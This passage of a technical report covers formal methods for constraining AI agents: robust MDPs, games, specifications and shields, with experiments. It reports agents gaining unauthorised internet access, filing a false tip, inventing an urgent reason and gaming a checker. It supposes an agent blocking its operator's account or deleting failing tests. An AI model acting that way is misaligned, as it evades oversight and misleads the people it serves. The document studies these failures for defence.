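In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent chooses an action and the next state is random, with known probabilities. A robust MDP allows for errors in these probabilities by giving each action in each state a set of possible distributions, called an uncertainty set. After the agent acts, the environment chooses a distribution from this set, and the next state is drawn from it. The value of a specification is the highest probability of satisfying it that the agent can guarantee, whichever distributions the environment chooses.

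Suppose the system rejects each attempt at revocation with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. An agent that keeps trying now closes access with probability 1, however the rejection probability varies within that range. The expected weight of a gap is at most 5/0.95, or about 5.3, but the weight of an individual gap is no longer bounded. Two rejections in a row produce a gap of at least 15, and their probability can be as high as 0.0025 for each exposure. Over 1,000 exposures, the chance of at least one such gap can reach 92 per cent. If exposures never stop, the agent will almost surely exceed any given bound eventually.

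If the upper limit were 1 instead of 0.05, the environment could reject every attempt, and the model would be the same as the original game. The model's usefulness therefore depends on evidence for the limits.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the exact value for any omega-regular specification when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. It also proves that both sides have optimal strategies that need no memory or randomness, once the specification's automaton is part of the state.

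For a fixed controller, their algorithm runs in polynomial time. It first finds the groups of states in which the environment can keep the play and violate the specification with probability 1. It then solves a linear program in which the environment steers one unit of probability through the states, sending as much as possible into those groups. To find the best controller, the algorithm repeatedly evaluates and improves one.

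Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that partially observable robust MDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, with polynomial-time translations in both directions. Each uncertainty set is a polytope whose corners can become moves in a game, because the environment can produce any distribution in the set by choosing at random among the corners.

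This equivalence determines which problems an algorithm can solve. The table covers the case where the environment sees everything and the agent does not.

| What the agent must guarantee | Safety | Guarantee | Recurrence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every possible play satisfies the rule | decidable | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| the rule holds with probability 1 | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
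| the probability can be as close to 1 as we like | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| the probability is at least a given p | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

All the decidable cases are EXPTIME-complete. If the environment also has only partial observation, it is not known whether the guarantee and recurrence cases in the second row are decidable. With full observation, every case in the table is decidable. Latha and colleagues use stochastic games to solve the last row for full observation, so the polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026 should apply there too.

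When an agent sees only part of the state, an engineer can therefore determine whether the agent can keep returning to compliance for ever with probability 1, but no general method can determine whether it can do so with probability at least 0.99. For a particular system, the engineer may still find a controller and prove a bound on that probability.

Both papers assume that the environment can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, and can choose them again at every step. This assumption is pessimistic if the true probabilities are unknown but constant, but too optimistic if someone attacks the system in a way that pushes the rejection rate outside the estimated range.

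### Comparing the agent with hindsight

Regret measures how much worse an agent does than if it had known the environment's strategy in advance. For costs, a controller's regret is the largest difference, over all environment strategies, between its cost and the lowest cost any controller could have achieved against that strategy.

Suppose revoking access has weight 7 in the access game, someone opens access, and the operator is either always free or always busy. The first two columns give the heaviest gap.

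| Controller | Operator free | Operator busy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always revoke | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Always ask | 2 | 8 | 1 |

With hindsight, the agent could have achieved 2 in the first case and 7 in the second. Always revoking has the better worst case, but always asking has much lower regret. If the environment can react to the agent's moves, the regret of asking rises to 4, because the operator might have been busy at first but free if the agent had waited one step.

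Hunter and colleagues study regret for several payoffs, including the mean payoff. In one of their examples, the agent can try the riskier of two routes once, and switch to the other if the environment sends it back. Against an environment that always makes the same move at the same vertex, this agent has no regret, because one failed attempt doesn't affect a long-run average. With gap weights, the failed attempt would still count, however long the run.

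For the mean payoff, the difficulty of deciding whether the agent can keep its regret below a threshold depends on the environment:

- If the environment may use any strategy, the problem is equivalent to solving an ordinary mean-payoff game.
- If it must always make the same move at the same vertex, the problem is PSPACE-complete.
- If it follows a fixed sequence of inputs that doesn't depend on the agent, the problem is undecidable, but it becomes NP-complete if the size of the agent's memory is fixed in advance.

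A weaker environment can thus make the computation harder. Low regret against the best choice in hindsight also does not guarantee safety, because if every available controller leaks the file, they can all have zero regret.

### Complying by sabotaging the assumption

A designer can write the assumption into the specification instead of weakening the opponent, so that the agent must comply only if the environment meets the assumption. The agent can then satisfy the specification by making the environment violate the assumption.

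In a two-state example, access repeatedly needs closing, and an operator sends a message each time. The rule is "if the operator's messages arrive infinitely often, the agent closes access infinitely often".

| State | Agent's move | Next state | Does a message arrive? | Does access close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | carry out the message | Connected | yes | yes |
| Connected | ignore the message | Connected | yes | no |
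| Connected | block the operator's account | Blocked | no | no |
| Blocked | do nothing | Blocked | no | no |

An agent satisfies the rule if it always carries out the messages and violates it if it always ignores them. An agent that blocks the operator also satisfies the rule, because the messages stop and the assumption becomes false. A synthesis algorithm may return either winning controller. If carrying out a message has weight 1 and the other moves have weight 0, an algorithm that also minimises the long-run average weight will return the controller that blocks the operator.

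Robust LTL doesn't prevent this. If the agent blocks the operator at the first step, the assumption and the guarantee both have the lowest value, 0000, so the implication has the highest, 1111.

Obliging games exclude such controllers. The agent must win, and after every history its strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to fulfil all the assumptions. Krishna and colleagues call strategies with this property graceful. Carrying out the messages is graceful, but blocking the operator isn't, because no message can arrive afterwards.

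A graceful agent may still give up too easily. If one door in the cleaning robot's apartment stays shut forever, the robot satisfies its specification even if it never cleans another room. Bloem and colleagues had addressed this earlier with strategies that meet as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Combining their method directly with obliging games takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

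Before the robot starts work, the adaptive method of Krishna and colleagues computes a library of graceful strategies, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy serves as many rooms as possible if those doors keep opening. Five doors require 32 strategies and ten require 1,024.

While the robot works, a monitor for each door estimates the probability that the door will keep opening. No finite observation can settle whether it will, but the estimate approaches the correct answer over time. At every step, the robot combines these estimates into a probability for each set of doors and draws a strategy from the library according to those probabilities.

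The proof that the agent settles on the best strategy with probability 1 requires two conditions. First, as long as the agent is graceful, its actions must not affect which assumptions the environment fulfils. Second, for any fixed strategy of the agent, the time between one fulfilment of such an assumption and the next must be bounded. In the team's benchmarks, the method settled within a few hundred steps, although the theoretical bound is exponential.

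These conditions suit doors and busy operators better than attackers, because someone who watches an agent and chooses when to interfere violates the first condition. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it does not limit how serious a lapse can be while the agent is still learning. The method counts all guarantees equally, so closing access to a medical file counts the same as closing access to a lunch menu.

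### A bound as an alarm

A proven bound remains useful even if the arena is wrong, because a violation can reveal the error. Suppose an agent is meant to follow the controller that always revokes access, which has value 5 in the original access game, and its log contains a gap of weight 7. No play that follows this controller in this arena has such a gap, so either something happened that the arena doesn't allow or the agent didn't follow the controller.

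Whether the execution or the arena was wrong can often be determined from the log. If access was open for one step, with weight 2, before the agent revoked it, the execution was wrong, because the agent made a move that exists in the arena but that the controller doesn't prescribe. If the agent revoked access at once, as prescribed, and access stayed open, the arena was wrong, because it has no edge for a rejected revocation.

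We can raise the alarm before the weight of the gap exceeds 5. The inner computation gave each vertex a rank, the lowest weight with which the agent can force a return from there: 5 for X, 7 for H and 4 for D. If the agent follows the optimal controller and the arena is right, the weight so far in the gap plus the current rank never exceeds 5. If the agent asks the operator instead, the sum is 1 + 7 = 8 as soon as it asks, which sets off the alarm even if, by luck, the operator is free and the gap ends with a weight of only 2.

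The test can show that the arena is wrong, but a log without violations doesn't confirm that it is right, because a missing move may not have occurred yet or may have left no trace in the log. The test also misses more when the bound is loose. The general formula gave a bound of 45 for this game, so an agent could reach eight times the game's true value without triggering an alarm at that bound.

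Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where a test of this kind would have applied. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. That description allows no contact with real computers, so a single contact would have refuted it.

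Anthropic looked for such contacts afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed one incident because models also had access in some runs outside that set. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, looking for signs such as public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The test is simple in principle, but someone has to apply it to runs where nobody expects the description to be wrong. A web address in a transcript also doesn't prove that a connection took place.

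Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This removed the missing moves from the environment instead of adding them to a description of it.

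## Can an agent's safety rules be written as a regular specification?

Even if the arena is correct, a proof covers only the rule as written, and the theorems about weighted limit games require that rule to be a regular specification. Some rules people give agents fit this form easily. Others can be defined exactly, but no DFA can check them, and still others depend on judgement.

| Rule | Group | What checking it takes |
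|---|---|---|
| Never send a draft before someone approves it. | regular | one bit: approved or not |
| Close each access grant, for a fixed list of accounts. | regular | one bit per account |
| After a shutdown order, take at most three more actions. | regular | a count up to three |
| Withdraw as many links as you publish, however many that is. | formal, not regular | a count without a limit |
| Outsiders must not learn from your replies whether the company plans a merger. | formal, not regular | a comparison of several runs |
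| Do not mislead anyone. | judgement | an understanding of what the reader will conclude |
| Respect the user's intent. | judgement | an understanding of what the user wants |

### What finite memory can track

A regular rule can still be ambiguous in English. Suppose an agent manages two accounts and always opens one just before closing the other. It eventually closes each account after opening it, so it satisfies two separate recurrence properties, one per account. But the accounts are never both closed at the same time, so it violates the single recurrence property "no access is outstanding". The designer has to decide which of these properties the rule means.

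The rule about links is not regular, because a DFA has a fixed number of states and the number of links has no limit. Suppose a DFA with 100 states could check the rule. We run it on 101 sequences, in which the agent publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 links. At least two of these sequences, with i and j links where i < j, must end in the same state. If the agent then withdraws i links, the DFA again ends in the same state in both cases. But no links are left in the first case and j − i are still live in the second, so the DFA gives the wrong answer in one of them. The same argument works for any number of states.

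There are two practical ways around this. If the platform caps links at 50, 51 states are enough. Alternatively, a program can check the current list of links at every step and output the label "none live" or "some live". The DFA then doesn't need to count, but the guarantee depends on that program.

### Secrecy compares several runs

Suppose an outsider asks an office agent whether the company plans a merger, and the agent can reply "no comment" or "ask the press office". Here are three possible agents:

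- One always replies "no comment".
- Another always replies "ask the press office".
- A third replies "no comment" if there is a merger plan and "ask the press office" if there isn't.

The first two agents reveal nothing, so a rule that judges runs one at a time has to accept all their runs. Together, those runs cover every combination of secret and reply, so the rule also accepts every run of the third agent, whose reply reveals the secret to anyone who knows how the agent behaves. No set of acceptable runs can allow the first two agents and exclude the third, so giving the rule more memory would not help.

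Henzinger and colleagues distinguish trace properties, which classify single runs, from hyperproperties, which classify sets of runs. Their standard example from computer security is observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same observable inputs to have the same observable outputs. The third agent violates it by replying differently to the same question from the outsider in the two cases.

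If a controller is a finite automaton, an engineer can check whether its replies depend on a secret by running two copies side by side. Both copies get the same question but different secrets, and the engineer searches the combined graph for a point where their replies differ. A simpler option is to use a stricter, regular rule, such as "after opening the merger file, send nothing to outsiders". This prevents leaks from the file but also blocks harmless messages, such as one about lunch. A designer can also use partial observation, since a controller that never sees the secret cannot reveal it.

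Secrecy also causes a problem for grading. A reply that singles out one of 1,024 equally likely project names reveals ten bits of information, but only if the agent would have replied differently for the other 1,023. A gap weight depends on one run alone, so it can't measure how much a reply reveals. Henzinger and colleagues study automata that combine the values of many runs. With the functions they study, these automata can't express limits on information flow that depend on counting runs, though other formalisms can.

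### Judgement hidden in a label

An agent that deletes a program's failing tests and then reports "all tests pass" has written a true sentence that misleads its reader. We could label such reports "misleading" and require that the label never occur. A two-state DFA can check this requirement, so it is regular. But deciding when the label applies is as hard as deciding whether the agent broke the original rule against misleading readers.

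The theory assumes that the labels in every game are given, but in deployment something has to assign them. An ordinary program can assign some of them, for example by checking the file system to see whether a link exists. For others, such as "confidential", the designer may need a classifier or a language model, which makes mistakes.

Suppose each step of a run has a 0.1% chance of a missed label, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is then 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.001%.

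The theorem remains true, but it applies only to runs whose labels are correct. The guarantee therefore holds with a probability of at least 37% over 1,000 steps, rather than in every run. The remaining 63% is the probability that the proof doesn't cover the run, not the probability of a violation, since many missed labels do no harm.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier might miss every scanned document, so that runs with scans contain hundreds of misses and other runs contain none. Without independence, we can still add up the chances of an error at each step to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one error. This limit is 10% for 100 steps, but for 1,000 steps it is 100%, which is useless. If an attacker discovers that the classifier misses scans, they can send scans on purpose, and the average error rate no longer matters much.

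The damage from a missed label also depends on whether the label describes a state or an event. In the access game, suppose the agent checks at every step whether access is open, with a 0.1% chance of missing it each time. Each miss keeps access open for one more step, which adds a weight of 2, and the agent will probably notice at the next check. Over 1,000 exposures, there is a 63% chance that some gap weighs 7 or more instead of 5, but only about a 0.1% chance that one weighs 9 or more. If the agent instead gets only one notice when someone opens access, and the agent misses that notice, access may stay open forever, which makes the value infinite. Labelling states is therefore safer wherever the agent can check them repeatedly.

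### How well do language models translate rules into LTL?

Few people who set rules for agents can write temporal logic, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it for them. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, randomly generated 897 different formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) and added 578 rewritten versions of them. They described each formula in English four times, once with fixed grammatical rules and three times with paraphrases by language models, which gave 5,900 pairs of a sentence and a formula. A translation counted as correct if a program found it logically equivalent to the original formula.

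| Model | Correct with instructions only | Correct with a few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

All five models did worse on more complex formulas. Failure was most strongly associated with the size of the formula's automaton, and had little association with the length of the English sentence. The largest formulas had 80 parts and the deepest had nine nested temporal operators, so many of the formulas were much harder than "never send before approval". Newer models may do better.

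Some of the failures were due to faulty paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote those that did not match their formulas. The rewrites covered 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised the average score by about ten percentage points. But this review could only raise scores, because it left out faulty paraphrases that some model had translated as expected.

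Reported accuracy varies widely between tests. Bayat and colleagues cite accuracies of about 95% to 100% on VLTL, an earlier benchmark with only 43 formula templates. When they ran their own five models on VLTL's requirements, the models got between 62% and 76% right. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the test set.

Translation also gets harder when the model has to connect the words to a particular environment. In a robot-navigation test, where phrases referred to coloured regions on a map, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of the requirements correctly. The synthesis tool found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements that it supported, and every one of those controllers met its specification. Most of the failures therefore happened before synthesis began.

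An earlier experiment suggests that letting a model write the specification is still better than letting it solve the problem itself. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, used GPT-4o on 20 navigation problems, each worded in three ways. The controller had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. GPT-4o filled in the coordinates of the targets and obstacles in a fixed code format instead of writing LTL, and a conventional synthesis tool then produced the controller.

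| Method | Correct statements, out of 60 | Problems solved in at least one wording, out of 20 | Problems solved in all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans the route itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| The model writes the specification | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| A second model also checks the specification | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The study's abstract gives Bayat and colleagues' result as a rise from 20% to 80%, counting a problem as solved if any one of its three wordings worked. When each wording is counted separately, the rise is from 12% to 65%, which is more relevant because a user normally writes a request only once.

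The team allowed at most two rounds of correction between the two models. In longer exchanges, the model that wrote the code sometimes learned to get past the checker with code that looked valid but was wrong.

### Well formed but wrong

A program can check whether a formula follows the grammar of LTL and whether two formulas are equivalent. But outside a benchmark there is no reference formula to compare with, because the author's intention exists only in their head and in an English sentence.

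A misplaced bracket can change what a safety rule requires. "Always (if access is open, it is eventually closed)" requires the agent to close access every time it is opened. "If (access is always open), it is eventually closed" is also well formed, but it requires only that access be closed at some point, so a run where access is closed at the start and then stays open forever satisfies it.

The word "until" is harder to translate correctly, because "p until q" in LTL requires q to happen eventually. If a model translates "send nothing until someone approves" with this operator, an agent that sends nothing still breaks the rule if approval never comes. The agent can't force anyone to approve, so a synthesis algorithm would report that no controller exists. The intended formula uses a weaker operator that allows q never to happen.

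Bayat and colleagues' 2026 pipeline is meant to catch such errors by using fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and asking the user to confirm it. But those rules translate the LTL operator as "until", so the user would see almost the same sentence they started with and probably approve it. The team has not yet measured how often users catch mistakes.

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) present a system called AutoSafeLTL in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*. It first checks a generated formula's grammar and replaces its basic statements with the closest ones from a fixed list. It then checks whether every sequence that satisfies the formula also satisfies a set of safety rules written in advance. If not, a language model uses a counterexample to revise the formula. The final formulas never violated the safety rules.

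This guarantee is exact, but it concerns the safety rules, not the user's intention. A contradictory formula would pass the comparison automatically, because no sequence satisfies it. The safety rules can also be wrong. Li and colleagues' running example, about a car's route, uses a rule of the form "if the manoeuvres always fit together in a certain way, then the car has always driven straight for a kilometre and arrived". If the car performs one manoeuvre at a time, the "if" part is true of every drive, so the rule requires that at every moment, even when setting off, the car has already arrived. They presumably meant that it should arrive eventually.

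### Trying to formalise published rules

The documents AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave are a more realistic test than random formulas. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code a month earlier and intends it to guide model development from 2027. Some of the code's rules are firmer, such as those that bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

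**Accepting shutdown.** The rule "after a shutdown order, take no action until someone restarts you" is a regular safety property. A weighted limit game allows a softer version. A prefix is compliant if the agent has carried out every shutdown order so far, and each action between an order and stopping has weight 1. A controller of value 3 therefore takes at most three actions between an order and stopping, which may be enough to save a file properly.

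An agent could satisfy either version by blocking the operator's account so that no order arrives. The designer can forbid changes to that account and to other listed parts of the shutdown system, and this rule is also regular. But an agent might also talk the operator out of giving the order. Forbidding all objections would conflict with OpenAI's rules as Mowshowitz (2026) describes them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under which models must support shutdown but should also flag disagreements with decisions. Telling an honest objection from manipulation requires judgement.

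**No circumvention through others.** Mowshowitz also reports a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. To cover delegation, the designer can include the moves of all the agent's helpers in the arena and apply each restriction to them too. The DFA doesn't have to count the helpers, because a forbidden action breaks the rule whoever takes it. Indirect action is harder to handle because it requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place. If an agent leaves a message in a shared document and another company's agent acts on it, we have to ask whether the second agent would have done the same without the message.

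The passage that Mowshowitz quotes requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. We can't tell from a log how the model regarded its surroundings. We can instead require the model to take the same actions in any two runs that differ only in signs of a test, or to take them with the same probabilities if it chooses at random. This condition is precise, but it compares runs, which makes it a hyperproperty, so it cannot be written as a regular specification. Engineers can test it by giving an agent the same task with and without such signs.

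Other parts of the Model Spec cannot be formalised. Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, but a formula contains only the letter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The same instruction can therefore require different actions depending on which user gives it. OpenAI also wrote, when explaining an earlier version, that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the document, whereas a DFA needs an answer for every sequence of labels before the agent starts.

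Examples could help settle such cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to make difficult decisions.

### The case for formalising only some rules

People who favour partial specification accept that most of such a document will stay informal. They would write a few rules formally and enforce them exactly, leaving everything else to training and human review. In Li and colleagues' system, experts similarly write the safety rules in advance and a language model handles the rest of the task.

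Safety games suit this approach because solving one identifies all the safe moves, and a trained model can then choose freely among them. If the agent can take only those moves, the rule holds regardless of how well the training worked, provided the arena and the labels are correct.

A short list of rules is also easier to get right. If each translated rule has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is 36% for 20 rules and 77% for five. Experts can examine five rules closely. They can also choose rules whose labels a program can check, such as "a link exists" or "the agent called the payment tool", which avoids most classifier errors.

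The main objection is that the worst lapses may fall outside the formal rules. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip is an example, because Anthropic's prohibitions included no general ban on submitting forms.

However, a simple rule such as "submit forms only on websites on an approved list" would have stopped the tip without any judgement about honesty. A program can check both the action and the address. The rule would also block many harmless forms, so whether to adopt it depends on how much useful work it would prevent.

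## What has been shown with language-model agents?

A rule such as "submit forms only on approved websites" has no effect unless some component enforces it while the agent works. Researchers have combined formal controllers with language models in two main ways. In one, an automaton determines the next step and the model fills in the content, such as the wording of a message. In the other, the model chooses the actions and a shield checks each one before it takes effect. Some shields are computed in advance by solving a game, while other systems called shields only compare each action with a list of rules.

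### From a specification to a shield

An engineer computes a shield before the agent starts work. For the file agent, which must ensure that no outsider ever obtains the file, the steps are:

1. Write the rule as a safety property and build the arena. If compliance depends on the history, run the rule's DFA alongside.
2. Solve the safety game backwards from Leak. The agent loses from Leak, Link, Urgent and Wait, and the other five vertices form the winning region.
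3. For each agent vertex in the winning region, list the moves that stay inside it. At Request, these are opening the file to the colleague's account and refusing.
4. While the agent works, keep track of the current vertex. If the model proposes a listed move, carry it out. Otherwise, carry out a listed move instead.

Suppose the model proposes to put off the request. That move leads to the trap at Wait, and a component that checks only for forbidden actions would miss it. The shield replaces the move with another, such as opening the file to the colleague's account. The play can never reach Leak, whatever the model proposes, so the engineer can put the same shield around a different model.

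A shield can also act before the model chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a pre-shield. A pre-shield gives the agent the set of safe actions, whereas a post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen. The software the paper describes can also treat the environment as random, and the user then sets the probability of safety that the shield must enforce.

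Recurrence properties need something more. In the access game, the agent can win from all four vertices, so leaving access open for another step never takes the play out of the winning region. A shield built as above would let the agent do this for ever. One remedy is to enforce a bound on the gap weight. The shield then permits a move only if the weight so far in the gap, the weight of the move and the rank of the next vertex add up to no more than the bound. With a bound of 8, the sums at X are:

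| Weight so far | Revoke | Leave open | Ask the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, permitted | 7, permitted | 8, permitted |
| 2 | 7, permitted | 9, blocked | 10, blocked |

After one step of open access the agent has to revoke it, so every gap ends and none weighs more than 8.

### A robot that takes orders in English

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, a paper from the KR conference of 2026, put a synthesised shield around a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning model gives an order such as "gallop forward quickly". Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates the order into 17 bits that set the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope and the battery level. The specification is written in LTL and includes rules such as these:

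- On slippery ground, the speed is at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 15.
- On a slope above level 8, the robot does not gallop.
- If the battery level is below 2, the robot does not jump.
- After an external disturbance, the robot eventually walks.

The 37 bits have about 137 billion possible combinations at each step, too many to list. The synthesis tool therefore uses the theory of bitvectors, which defines arithmetic and comparisons for binary words of a fixed length. In a 4-bit word, for example, 15 + 1 wraps around to 0. The tool replaces each comparison, such as "the speed is at most 3", with a yes-or-no variable. A solver determines which of these variables can be true together, and an ordinary LTL synthesis program solves the resulting game. If the shield has to correct an action, a function computed in advance returns a 17-bit word that satisfies the required comparisons. Every word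 has a fixed length, so the game is finite and an algorithm can always solve it.

Rodríguez and Sánchez synthesise a shield rather than the whole controller because, they argue, any model of legs and ground small enough to solve would be drastically simplified. A shield needs to model only what its rules mention.

They tested four versions of the robot in 120 runs each, with 1,000 steps per run, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

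| Who gave the orders | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| a person | 495 | 0 |
| a planning model | 560 | 0 |
| a planning model that also read explanations of the corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield and with a person giving the orders, the robot broke a rule about once per run. The proof predicts zero violations with the shield, so finding none mainly confirms that the team implemented the shield correctly. The runs could not test the model of the environment, because the simulation stays within some of the same limits. For instance, the specification assumes that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulation never changes it by more. No run could break the rule about disturbances, because that rule sets no deadline.

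The zeros also don't cover harms that the rules omit. None of the example rules restricts what the robot does near an obstacle, so a robot could walk slowly into a child without breaking any of them.

The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 milliseconds available. The paper reports 3.58 milliseconds for the language model's translation, which is remarkably short for a hosted model, and does not explain why. The shield's time does not depend on that figure.

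In 160 further runs with odd orders such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened at a rate of about 7%, and its corrections lowered the robot's average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. The unshielded robot broke a rule 123 times in these runs. If the 7% refers to steps, the shield intervened about 90 times as often as the unshielded robot broke a rule. The shield may have acted early to avoid later violations, or one violation may have lasted many steps. The study did not measure whether the shielded robot still did what people asked.

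Explaining the corrections to the planning model reduced the number of repeated unsafe proposals by 59% on average in longer runs of 10,000 steps. The planner still made some, so the explanations could not replace the shield.

### An automaton that directs a story

In an older experiment, the automaton directed the model instead. In *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025) had GPT-4 write interactive adventure stories. They wrote the rules in Temporal Stream Logic (TSL), which adds functions and yes-or-no tests to LTL. The synthesis algorithm determines when the program uses each function but does not depend on how the function works, so a function can be a call to a language model.

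One rule is that the player may visit a cave only after visiting a town and a market. Each turn of the game then has three steps:

1. A model reads the previous passage and answers questions such as "Is the player in a market?"
2. The automaton uses the answers and its current state to select an instruction, such as "take the player to a cave".
3. A model writes the next passage from this instruction, the player's input and a summary of the story.

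The team played 75 games of 20 turns for each row and method below, and a single violation counted against the whole game.

| Rules | Games without a violation, with the automaton | Games without a violation, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| town and market before cave | 96% | 86.6% |
| the same, and the story starts in a forest | 96% | 89.3% |
| town and market before cave, and a visit to a town after three safe choices if the player is in a cave | 98.7% | 14.7% |
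| all of these | 97.3% | 16% |

Without the automaton, GPT-4 did worst when it had to count the player's safe choices. Counting errors spoiled 101 of its 300 games, but none of the games with the automaton, which stores the count in its state. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and current models may well be able to count three safe choices without the automaton.

The synthesis proof shows that the automaton always gives its instructions in a permitted order, but not that the model follows them. In 9 of the 300 games with the automaton, the story broke a rule because the model didn't write what the automaton had instructed. The specification explicitly assumes that a passage will take the player to a cave when the automaton's instructions call for one, and the guarantee no longer holds when that assumption fails.

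Later work used language models for more of the process. In *Combining LLM Code Generation with Formal Specifications and Reactive Program Synthesis* (2024), a model translates English into TSL, a synthesis tool generates the program's control flow, and a model writes the remaining functions. The control flow therefore satisfies the specification regardless of what the functions contain. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), reasoning models handle the whole process from English requirements to a hardware circuit, which a verifier then checks.

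### Agents that follow a company manual

The shield in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an office agent's work. It supervises agents whose tasks are governed by a written manual. In the paper's travel example, the agent must check the distance before it books anything, must not book flights of less than 500 km, and may choose business class only if the reason is urgent and there is no economy seat. The agent must also book the trip before it finishes.

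Claude Opus 5 first translates the manual into LTL formulas and into constraints on the details of each tool call, such as the class of a ticket. An algorithm turns the formulas into a game in which the environment chooses the tools' results. The algorithm marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress, rather than fixing one move per vertex. While the agent works, the shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a permitted one. For example, if the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the shield suggests checking the distance first. If the agent tries to finish before booking, the shield refuses.

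The prohibitions are easier to enforce than the duty to book. The shield can block a forbidden call whatever the tools return, but the booking system might reject every attempt, and then no strategy can produce a booking. Anand and colleagues count a call as safe if some compliant way to complete the task still exists, which is weaker than requiring a strategy that works for every possible tool result. On MANTRA, one of their benchmarks, the shield lets the agent finish after 25 tool calls even if a duty is still undone.

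The main score is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five independent runs. On the four sets of MANTRA tasks, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 14 to 27 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3 to 14. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. A small open model, Llama 3.1, improved from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks from another benchmark.

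Even with the shield, the two proprietary models scored only between 26% and 77% on the MANTRA tasks. A wrong translation of the manual or a wrong label can still make a run fail, and a run also fails if the agent breaks no rules but doesn't complete the task.

The experiments also show why it helps to suggest a next step. One user asked for a business-class ticket without giving an urgent reason, and unshielded agents often made up an urgent reason. AgentSpec, a rule checker that Anand and colleagues used for comparison, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. Another guard, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run because it wrongly required the agent to ask the user for confirmation.

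### Checking rules without solving a game

Each rule in AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, conditions and a response. For instance, before a money transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The check takes only milliseconds, but the method does not look ahead for traps such as Wait.

Researchers tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, using ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result shows that the rules cover those risks, but not that they would catch new ones.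 Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught about 71% of the household hazards.

The results for an agent that writes and runs code are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues report intercepting over 90% of risky programs. In their detailed figures, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. In 58 of the other 89, the agent had not written the flaw the test asked for. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in the side-channel weakness category. When the team inspected the flagged programs, they found about one in six harmless.

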